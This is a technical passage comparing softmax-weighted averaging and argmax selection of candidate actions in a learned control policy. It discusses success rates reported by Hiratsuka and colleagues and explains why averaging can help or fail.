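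Hiratsuka and colleagues found a large advantage for softmax weights, but they used the weights to average the eight candidates instead of drawing one. The temperature was 0.3 times the standard deviation of the scores, which gave about as much averaging as weighting two candidates equally. On long tasks, the partly trained model succeeded 44.2% of the time with the average and 34.4% with argmax, over 500 episodes each. After more training, the rates were 78.2% and 77.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

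Averaging can cancel random errors in the candidates without making the choice more random, so the gain is not evidence for sampling. Averaging can also fail where drawing a single candidate would not. If one candidate passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may run into it. The scoring network had learned to rank candidates by their closeness to recorded actions from successful episodes, so its scores were not Q-values. In a further test, Hiratsuka and colleagues trained an extra network to adjust the starting noise while the system used argmax. Argmax then did slightly better than averaging, at 53.4% against 51.8%.
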